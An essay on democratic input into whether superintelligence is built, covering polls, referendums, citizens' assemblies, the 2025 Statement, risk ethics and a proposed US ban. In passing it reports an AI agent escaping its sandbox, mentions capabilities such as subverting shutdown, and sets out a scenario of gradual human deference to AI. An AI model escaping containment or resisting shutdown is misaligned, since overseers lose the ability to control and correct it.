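# Should the public decide whether superintelligence is built? Democratic input, polls and votes

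## What is being decided, and the ways a public can have a say

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. If they succeed, the result will affect billions of people who have had no chance to object. Whether and how those people should have a say is now a political question. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, called for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others would leave the decision to elected governments, experts, or randomly selected citizens.

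The word "superintelligence" has other uses, some of them misleading. The Washington Times (2025) gave the usual loose definition, theoretical systems that far surpass human abilities in every cognitive domain, and noted that developers define advanced AI differently. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026) summarises a stronger definition from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which a superintelligent system could beat the smartest people even when they had AI to help them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) defines it as a system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. The US executive branch now has orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super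 Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so an American "Super Intelligence" policy may concern an ordinary chatbot.

### Who decides now

In practice the decision belongs to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Lazar and Pascal write that the choice lies with "a few people at very few companies". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making such decisions (Fortune, 2025). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei answered "no one".

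The companies say openly that they are working towards superintelligence. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and wrote that AI already speeds up scientific discovery and strengthens defences against cyber attack.

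The alarm that AI systems cause is another sign of what they can do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because an AI agent had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which gives a company that pauses alone a reason not to do so again.

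Governments could make this decision instead of the companies. The US government matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and so far it has preferred agreements and executive action to laws. In mid-September 2026 Congress was still far from passing guardrails and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside an accord with industry. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

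Executive action has since gone further than that speech would suggest. Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and then set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In October, as it began work, the Force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that government approval before release is, in effect, the administration's current approach, though Congress has passed no licensing law. So it is roughly true that a few companies decide whether to build superintelligence and how fast to go, but the government increasingly has a say in what they release.

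### Four decisions that often run together

"Deciding about superintelligence" can mean deciding whether to build it, when to build it, what safeguards to use, or what values it should have.

Companies have been most willing to consult the public about values. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. It trained a research model on a lightly edited version of the list, and later used one clause in training a model that it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) groups this project with similar experiments at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Lazar and Pascal welcome such efforts but argue that they are not democratic control, because whoever accepts the input also controls the agenda and chooses where input is welcome. The Anthropic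 project supports their argument, since participants could say how a model should behave but the company kept the decision to build one.

Governments have done more on safeguards. The auditors and incident reports are safeguards, as are most provisions of the three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, none of which Congress has passed. Under all three, a new regulator in the US Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

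Timing became a prominent issue in September 2026, when Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly and Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore (2026) recounts these events in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Landemore doubts that the companies can slow down by agreeing among themselves, because the American and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage. Under the SAFE AI Act, one of the three American bills, a federal agency could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow.

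That leaves the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. Lazar and Pascal complained that public debate had dealt only with guardrails and skipped whether people want the technology. An exchange in November 2026 shows how easily people confuse this question with how to govern AI. Amodei, answering a news report, wrote that he had always wanted AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that no one had voted for the attempt to build superintelligence, and that no one would if given the chance. Amodei was talking about how to govern AI, and Lovely about whether anyone should have started building it. Both could be right, although Lovely's prediction about how people would vote needs evidence.

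One objection to giving this question so much attention comes from *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), which argues that talk of a godlike future machine distracts from harms AI does now, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers, and casts AI companies as humanity's indispensable guardians. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' account of their own role, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from the decision, since a public decision on whether to build superintelligence would take that role away from the companies.

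The four decisions also overlap. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. This safeguard rule would affect timing, and if no developer could ever show that its safeguards were adequate, it would amount to a decision not to build. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

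The default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything, therefore matters a great deal. At present building continues, but under a ban like the one the 2025 Statement requested, it would wait. Public procedures are often slow and sometimes end without a result, so the choice of default can settle the outcome before anyone votes. This is one reason the dispute over the public's role is mostly about whether and when to build. A society that has not settled those two questions can still improve safeguards and debate values, but companies keep building in the meantime.

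### Forms of democratic input

Democratic input is any organised way for the wider public to inform, constrain or make a decision. The clearest distinction is between polls and votes. A poll shows decision-makers what people think without binding anyone, whereas a vote changes what they must do or what they risk by ignoring the result.

The table sets out the main forms, from the least authority to the most.

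| Form | Who takes part | What they learn first | Who must act on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poll | A sample of people, often one or two thousand, who stand in for the population | Usually only what is in the question | No one |
| Consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond, which often means organisations and people with a stake | Whatever the government or company publishes about its plans | No one, though officials may have a duty to consider the responses |
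| Citizens' assembly | Typically a few dozen to a few hundred people, drawn by lot to mirror the population | Evidence from experts and advocates, then discussion with one another | Usually no one, unless the body that set it up has promised to act |
| Law passed by elected representatives | Legislators, whom voters chose with many issues in mind | Hearings, staff advice and lobbying; the voters may learn little | Everyone whom the law covers, until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down |
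| Advisory referendum | The whole electorate, on one question | A public campaign, which voters may follow or ignore | No one in law, but politicians who defy the result must answer for it |
| Binding referendum | The whole electorate, on one question | The same kind of campaign | The government, which must carry the result out |

An advisory referendum ranks above a law, although it has no legal force, because the ranking follows how directly a result carries the public's own authority. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was advisory. Most members of Parliament had favoured staying, and Parliament could lawfully have ignored the result, but it voted to begin the departure. An election reveals much less about public opinion on any single issue. How much it reveals depends on salience, which is how heavily the issue weighs in people's choice of whom to vote for.

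Some procedures combine these forms. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample, brief its members, let them discuss the question and then survey them again. The result is not binding, as with an ordinary poll, but the second set of answers comes from people who have heard the arguments. A government can also ask an assembly to draft a question and then put it to the whole electorate.

Procedures with the same name can differ in how much power they have. Ovadya and colleagues grade procedures by how much authority an institution gives up, on a scale modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. At level 0, the company or government writes the rules alone. At level 1, a democratic process produces recommendations, which the institution can use as it likes. At level 2, the process produces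 finished rules, which take effect unless the institution amends or vetoes them in a way fixed beforehand. At level 3, the institution has no veto. At level 4, it has committed in advance to hold a binding process whenever a stated condition is met. At level 5, it no longer decides when or how to hold such processes.

A citizens' assembly could sit at level 1, 2 or 3, depending on what its sponsor has promised. Collective Constitutional AI informed Anthropic's choices, which puts it at level 1. A government that pledged to hold a binding vote before any company trained a model past a stated threshold would be at level 4. But more authority is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a higher level commits everyone to a bad decision.

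Where people live also limits how they can have a say. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, although about half of its states let citizens put measures on the ballot. A national vote binds only the country that holds it, while a superintelligent system would affect people in every country. To address this, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments. It could represent more of the people affected than any parliament does, but it would have to persuade governments to act because it would have no authority over them.

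### Four views, and where they part

The strictest view is that nobody may build superintelligence until the public has consented, since everyone would bear the risk. Defenders of representative government reply that voters elect governments to make decisions of this size, and that officials can study the evidence, bargain with other states and lose their jobs if they choose badly. Sceptics of public opinion doubt that most people know enough about the technology for their views to settle the matter. Supporters of citizens' assemblies accept much of this but propose giving a representative group the time and evidence that the wider public lacks.

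Some of this disagreement is about principle, mainly whether a risk to everyone requires everyone's permission, but much of it is about facts. If people answer polls more casually than they vote, a large majority in a survey falls short of consent. That doubt applies to every poll on superintelligence, where the wording of a question may matter more than in a survey about taxes. If legislators and companies barely respond when opinion shifts, the case for leaving the decision to elected governments loses much of its democratic appeal. How earlier publics dealt with dangerous technologies is evidence about whether the sceptics are right to doubt ordinary people's judgement.

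Time is a problem for all four views. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and Altman's estimate of a "couple of years" dates from February 2026.

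## The case for requiring public consent before superintelligence is built

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore keep the ban in place by withholding its support, but could not end it while scientists still disagreed about safety.

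The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement had 32,214 signatures before the end of the month, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

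In March 2023, an earlier open letter from the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Two months later, Altman and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that called only for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The 2025 Statement proposes a ban with no end date, but on a narrower range of work. Mowshowitz, who signed it, takes it to cover only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI products alone. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the scientific condition but leaves out the public one, under which a developer could lack permission to build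 a system even after proving to every scientist's satisfaction that it was safe.

The text does not specify who would impose the ban, which research counts as development, whose buy-in matters, how large a majority is "strong", or who would announce that the conditions had been met. The definition of the target also varies slightly. The preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the institute's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks", a level that a system could reach sooner. When the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any concrete version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

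Tegmark's comparison is a fair defence of making the demand. It works less well for the conditions for ending the ban, because campaigners against child labour never promised to allow it again once the public supported it. A ban that lasts until there is strong public buy-in needs a way to determine when that buy-in exists. The institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement, but the Statement doesn't specify a poll as the test, and a referendum would be a very different test.

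### A risk imposed on everyone

The simplest argument for asking the public is that they would live with the consequences. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, puts the intuition in personal terms: I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. The general version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's Roman law code that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who brought the principle into modern democratic theory, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also saw that it had strange implications.

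Lazar and Pascal make this kind of argument about AGI. In a democracy, the people are sovereign and govern as equals. AGI could disrupt their economy, politics and communities more than any earlier innovation. Its arrival is not inevitable, so pursuing it is a choice, and a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life that choice would change. They conclude that people's future with AI should be one they have "consciously chosen together". Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than AGI and would presumably be more disruptive, so the argument applies to it at least as strongly.

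Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. The people harmed have no legal way to object because they live in other countries, and one government sends soldiers. A company that builds superintelligence in California would put most of the world in a similar position.

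But influence is weaker than consent. Fung and Gray count a chance to speak at a council meeting, a protest march, or a rule that requires decision-makers to review the effects of what they do as influence. A developer could hold hearings in every capital, ignore them all, and still satisfy an undemanding version of the principle. The argument needs a premise about risk to show that the public should have a veto rather than just a say.

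In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that every person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. "Prima facie" means that other considerations can override the right, but Hansson thinks this should rarely happen unless the exposure is in the person's own interest. Standard risk analysis does not recognise such a right. It adds up all harms and benefits, whoever receives them, so a polluting factory can pass the test even if its neighbours breathe all the fumes and see little of the money. Hansson would instead require the factory's owners to justify exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith. By that standard, a forecast that superintelligence will make the world vastly richer is not enough to justify building it, because Ms Smith may see little of the wealth and would still face the danger.

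*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) uses a gas leak at a chemical factory to show how comparing expected deaths can mislead. The manager can send in the only repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10. Hansson holds that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. Most of that unfairness would disappear if he volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same, so consent matters a great deal on this view.

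A right against risk, taken literally, would bring ordinary life to a halt. Anyone could forbid others to drive through their town or heat a house with coal, and Hansson concedes that requiring everybody's actual consent would create "a society of stalemates". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls this the paralysis problem and concludes that it seems fatal to the right unless someone can say how large a risk must be to violate it. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the common-sense position that some risks need the exposed person's consent and others do not.

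Nobody has found a principled line between risks that require consent and risks that don't, but superintelligence may not be a borderline case. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a risk of death too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that it is hard to find any above one in 10,000. These figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. Still, a 1 percent chance of extinction from superintelligence would be a hundred times the highest of them. Driving is also different because drivers expose one another to similar risks and each gains from being allowed to drive. The argument depends partly on an estimate of the danger that experts dispute, and it will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

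A harder problem for supporters of the Statement is that Hansson's right belongs to individuals. If 80 percent of the public approved of superintelligence, the other 20 percent would still face a risk they had refused. Requiring unanimity would mean never building it, since someone among billions of people will always object. "Strong public buy-in" is a reasonable compromise between one person's veto and a bare majority, but it relies on the democratic idea that a fair collective decision binds the people who lose, as well as on the individual right.

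### How much risk is worth taking

Engineers may know better than anyone how likely a system is to fail, but they can't work out from that how much risk society should accept, or in return for what. Two people could agree that superintelligence has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most diseases, yet disagree about building it without either making a technical mistake. One might want it built because she is dying of cancer, while the other might oppose it because he is healthy and has small children.

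Hansson concludes that experts should investigate facts and options and leave the decision to politics. Risk analysts tend to count what is measurable, mainly deaths and financial losses. They leave out harms such as cultural impoverishment, social isolation and tension between classes, which a political process can at least discuss. Much of what worries people about superintelligence is of this kind. The Statement's preamble mentions losses of freedom and dignity along with extinction.

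Choosing how to weigh the risk of superintelligence is itself a value judgement. One standard method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. This works well for road safety, because chance evens out over thousands of accidents. If compulsory seat belts would cut expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year really will survive. But chance does not even out over a single decision. Hansson notes that no number of other decisions could average out a nuclear war, and the same is true of losing control of a superintelligent system. A person may still choose to follow the method, but rationality does not require it.

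The amount of evidence people should demand also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. Somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks whether they may pull the trigger. Hansson could reasonably refuse, even though nothing about the gun has changed. This complicates the Statement's scientific condition, because even if scientists agreed on the probability that a system would escape control, science could not settle how low that probability must be for the system to count as safe. Experts can also be wrong, and Hansson points out that for everyone else this possibility may be the largest part of the risk.

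None of this requires the public to understand neural networks. In *Objection 1* (2024), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel accepts that most people don't understand them and doesn't want the public to dictate the details of AI policy, but thinks it should answer broader questions, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all. Daniel Colson, who runs the non-profit AI Policy Institute, told Samuel that voters are the right people to ask about what direction society should take.

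The argument shows that engineers have no special authority over the choice, but not that the whole public must make it directly. Hansson criticises leaving risk to experts, but the non-experts Hansson defends include elected representatives. Legislatures already decide how much air pollution to tolerate without holding a referendum each time, so a supporter of the Statement has to explain why superintelligence needs more than a legislature's decision.

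### A choice that voters may be unable to reverse

One argument for requiring consent beforehand is that superintelligence might end voters' ability to undo their mistakes. Normally they can replace a government and repeal its laws, and people who lose a vote accept the result partly because they can try again. A system could end this by killing people or escaping their control, but Lazar and Pascal describe a less obvious way that does not require the AI to disobey anyone.

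If AGI did most cognitive work better than most people, it would also be better at writing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools, workplaces and the agencies that run health care, public safety and elections would have good reason to let it do so. People would then be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and later to let it set society's priorities. As new problems came faster than human institutions could deal with them, giving it general authority might look sensible. Citizens would have given up self-government without ever deciding to. Formal powers to overrule the system might not help much, because decades of research on automation suggest that people who supervise a machine do badly when they suddenly have to take over. Lazar and Pascal think this deference could be irreversible.

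This forecast has many steps, and the public could refuse at any of them. For example, a country might build superintelligence but forbid it to run elections. That possibility is a reason to hold later votes as well as one at the start. But refusing would become harder as institutions came to depend on the system, and the first decision may be the only one the public can be sure of making.

A society that postpones superintelligence can still choose to build it later, whereas building it may permanently end the society's ability to decide. Waiting can also do harm. Bengio, though a signatory, says that advances in AI could help solve major global problems, and a later decision to build would come too late for people who die before a cure arrives. The survivors, however, would still be free to reconsider. The irreversibility argument is therefore about who keeps the power to decide, and someone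 who thinks the benefits are enormous and the danger slight could accept it and still believe that delay would do too much harm.

The irreversibility of the decision supports requiring more than a bare majority. A patient who agrees to a long course of treatment can usually stop halfway, but nobody could withdraw consent to a system that was already beyond control. A 51 percent majority might vanish within a year, so it is a poor basis for going ahead.

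### When the most optimistic developer decides

Letting each developer decide alone whether to build superintelligence is a problem even if all of them are careful, honest and concerned only with the good of humanity. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) compare the problem to an auction. Bidders independently guess what an item is worth, and the highest guesser wins, often by overpaying. Likewise, when several people judge whether a risky project would do good, the one who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate. In 1859, many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and rabbits became a plague across the country.

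If a project is harmful, and each of *N* independent actors has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that superintelligence is safe to build, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one builds it. With ten developers, each still with a 10 percent chance of error, that figure rises to 65 percent.

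Real developers are not independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that at least one of them errs would stay at 10 percent however many there were. For five developers, the true figure is therefore between 10 and 41 percent, if 10 percent is right for each. But 10 percent may be too low, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, whereas AI companies also have investors and rivals, which give them a reason to believe that their systems are safe.

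Deciding together makes a mistake much less likely. If the same five developers voted and obeyed the majority, the decision would be wrong only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is under 1 percent if their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less ready to act alone, for example by deferring to existing laws or holding a majority vote. They add that the problem is worse when the act is irreversible, as building superintelligence might be.

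However, most of the improvement in this calculation comes from holding any vote at all, and a vote among five companies is not public consent. The case for a wider electorate rests on two further points, which Bostrom and colleagues raise but do not settle. The first is moral. If two of three capable actors favour a project and almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, a vote among only those three looks like the wrong one to hold. The second concerns who becomes capable. People who think a technology is too dangerous do not spend years learning to build it, so a vote among those who can build it leaves out many of the people who judged that nobody should. This seems especially true of AI companies, since a person convinced that superintelligence would be a disaster is unlikely to start a company to create it.

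The same mathematics counts against giving too many people a veto. If a safe and beneficial superintelligence project needed approval from ten countries, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the project would have a 65 percent chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can stop a resolution. Even the Statement contains two vetoes, one for scientists and one for the public. Its supporters can accept some mistaken delay if they believe a mistaken launch would be far worse, but a consent rule would work better as one collective vote than as a long series of permissions.

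*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that dissidents have often been responsible for progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. His case is also a poor model for an AI developer, because the leak gave the public information with which to judge its government, while a company that built superintelligence in defiance of the public would be taking a decision away from it.

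### Inventions that nobody voted on

One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, including fire, the printing press, cars, television and mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. The reader wrote that new technologies have always caused alarm, and that the conditions looked like an excuse to block AI more or less for ever. Samuel considers a similar objection, that if inventors had waited for permission, the world might have gone without electricity. People who make this objection often cite a line of doubtful origin about Henry Ford's customers wanting faster horses.

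Samuel replies that consulting millions of people was barely possible before the printing press or the telegraph, so the lack of consultation then proves little about what is right today. The danger is a larger difference, because cars kill many people but nobody expected them to wipe out humanity. Governments did seek controls on the few technologies that might do so, and Samuel cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the limits on human cloning and early recombinant DNA research.

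These examples show that societies can restrain a technology, but they are weaker evidence for requiring public consent. Diplomats negotiated the treaties and governments ratified them, while scientists organised the pause in recombinant DNA research. No public vote authorised the atomic bomb. Supporters of the Statement are asking for something new, and they should probably admit it. Their best defence is that the danger is also new and that developers themselves warn of it. Russell observes that, by the developers' own account, the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, a warning few inventors of cars or televisions gave about their products.

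### Whether using AI counts as consent

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Others infer that the public has already agreed to what the AI companies are doing, because ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, faster growth than any earlier consumer application.

Samuel rejects the inference because consent has to be informed and free. Many users do not know, for example, how much energy AI consumes. Others use a technology because they would fall behind without it. Samuel would rather not be on the social network X but needs it for work, and many young people in one survey felt pressure to use social media but wished it had never been invented. Neither point is decisive, since people agree to many things under mild pressure and without reading the details.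 If gaps in knowledge cancelled consent, they would also cast doubt on a referendum that approved superintelligence, unless voters had learned a good deal first.

Samuel's other reply is more convincing. Someone who freely chooses a chatbot to write shopping lists has not agreed to the building of a machine that surpasses all humans. Samuel contrasts AI for a particular purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, with the attempt to build a general reasoner, and a person can want one without the other. People who use no AI would also be exposed to the risk without having agreed to anything. Popular products do show that people value what AI can already do. That is a reason not to ban existing tools, but the Statement does not propose banning them.

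### Whose consent counts

A rule that requires consent must specify whose consent it requires, and the all-affected principle makes this difficult. The philosopher Robert Goodin set out the difficulty in 2007, and Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates it with a project that would affect only one person if it went ahead and only a different person if it did not. If only those whom the decision actually affects may vote, nobody can know who they are until the vote is over. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any of the options might affect. But money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, so almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted that this meant giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

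Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries between groups of voters, and on Goodin's reading it draws none. That is a serious fault for most decisions, since a worldwide electorate would be absurd for something like a town's parking rules. It matters much less for superintelligence, because a technology that could kill everyone affects everyone, so a worldwide electorate is the right one in theory. Even Lagerspetz accepts that a world government would properly handle a few global issues.

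There is no world government and no way to hold a world vote. Americans, who could in principle decide what American companies do, make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Lagerspetz warns against assuming that when the whole group cannot decide, the right to decide passes to the next largest group that can. *Defining the demos* suggests letting each group govern itself but forbidding it to impose harms on outsiders. A country could then refuse to have superintelligence built on its territory, but its approval would not entitle it to endanger everyone else. Doubt about whose consent counts would therefore weaken a country's approval far more than its refusal. Taken to its limit, though, this approach gives every country a veto, with the high risk of wrongful blocking that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

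Children and future people cannot vote under any of these schemes. Lagerspetz limits the principle to competent adults and notes that someone appointed to speak for the unborn would not be their representative in the usual sense, because they could not have chosen that person. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out of the vote does not violate the principle. Even if that is correct, the argument does not apply to children alive today, who would live with the result longest. Parents and other adults would have to vote with them in mind, as they do on schools or public debt.

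Public consent would not include everyone with a stake in superintelligence, however it was organized, but it would give far more of the people at risk a say than leaving the choice to the companies. It is less clear how large the electorate must be, and whether its members must vote on the question themselves. Lazar and Pascal write that people in a democracy should govern together "at least through our representatives", which would allow a parliament to give consent on the public's behalf.

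## The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Democracies usually leave decisions to elected representatives and rarely hold referendums. Many people who want a democratic decision about superintelligence think elected representatives should make this one too. Voters would choose who governs and make their opinions known, while legislatures and ministers would decide whether and when anyone may build superintelligence.

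### How closely representatives should follow opinion

In 1774 the English city of Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about whether voters could instruct them how to vote. Henry Cruger accepted that they could. Edmund Burke rejected this in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, arguing that a representative owes voters his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke thought laws should come out of debate, and that instructions settled the matter beforehand, among people hundreds of miles from the debate. Political theorists call Burke's kind of representative a trustee and Cruger's a delegate.

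Suppose most voters in a district want superintelligence banned, but their representative concludes after secret briefings that a ban would only let a hostile government get the technology. A representative acting as a delegate would vote for the ban anyway, while one acting as a trustee would vote against it and explain why to the voters.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to them. Someone who only relays their orders, or who ignores their wishes, is not representing them. Representatives may depart from what their voters want, but not persistently, and only for a reason they can explain in terms of the voters' own interests. On this account, a legislature that let companies build superintelligence against the wishes of a large and settled majority would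 owe that majority a good explanation, and telling them they don't understand the technology would not be enough.

Voters also need a way to punish a trustee who gets it wrong. Burke supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and withdrew from the 1780 election there once defeat looked certain. (He was soon back in Parliament for Malton, a borough that his patron controlled, so the punishment was mild.)

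A newly elected government can reverse a mistaken ban on superintelligence, but perhaps not a mistaken decision to build it. Trustees can therefore claim more freedom to ban it than to permit it, and a government that wants to permit it has reason to act more like a delegate and secure public support first. Burke didn't include this condition, but he was not considering laws that might be impossible to repeal.

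### What a legislature can do that a referendum cannot

Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a text that somebody else has written, while a legislature can rewrite it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an example of a text that needs rewriting. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, is its sponsor in the House. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

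*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would halt work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek agreements to stop development in other countries.

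The bill's definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only equalled a competent office worker at many tasks might be illegal, and Reason (November 2026) ran a critical article under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* In a referendum, someone who wanted to forbid superintelligence but keep today's chatbots would have to accept or reject the whole text. A congressional committee could quickly change "match or exceed" to "significantly outperform". Casar has already shown some flexibility. Reason reports that in November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

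The bill describes its ban as permanent, but that ban might be easier to lift than the one in the 2025 Statement. A later Congress could repeal the Act like any other law, without waiting for scientists to agree or the public to approve.

The Act has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Defenders of representative government would have to accept the result if Congress debated the ban and voted it down, but not if the bill died without a vote, because building would then continue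 by default and no legislator would have had to defend it.

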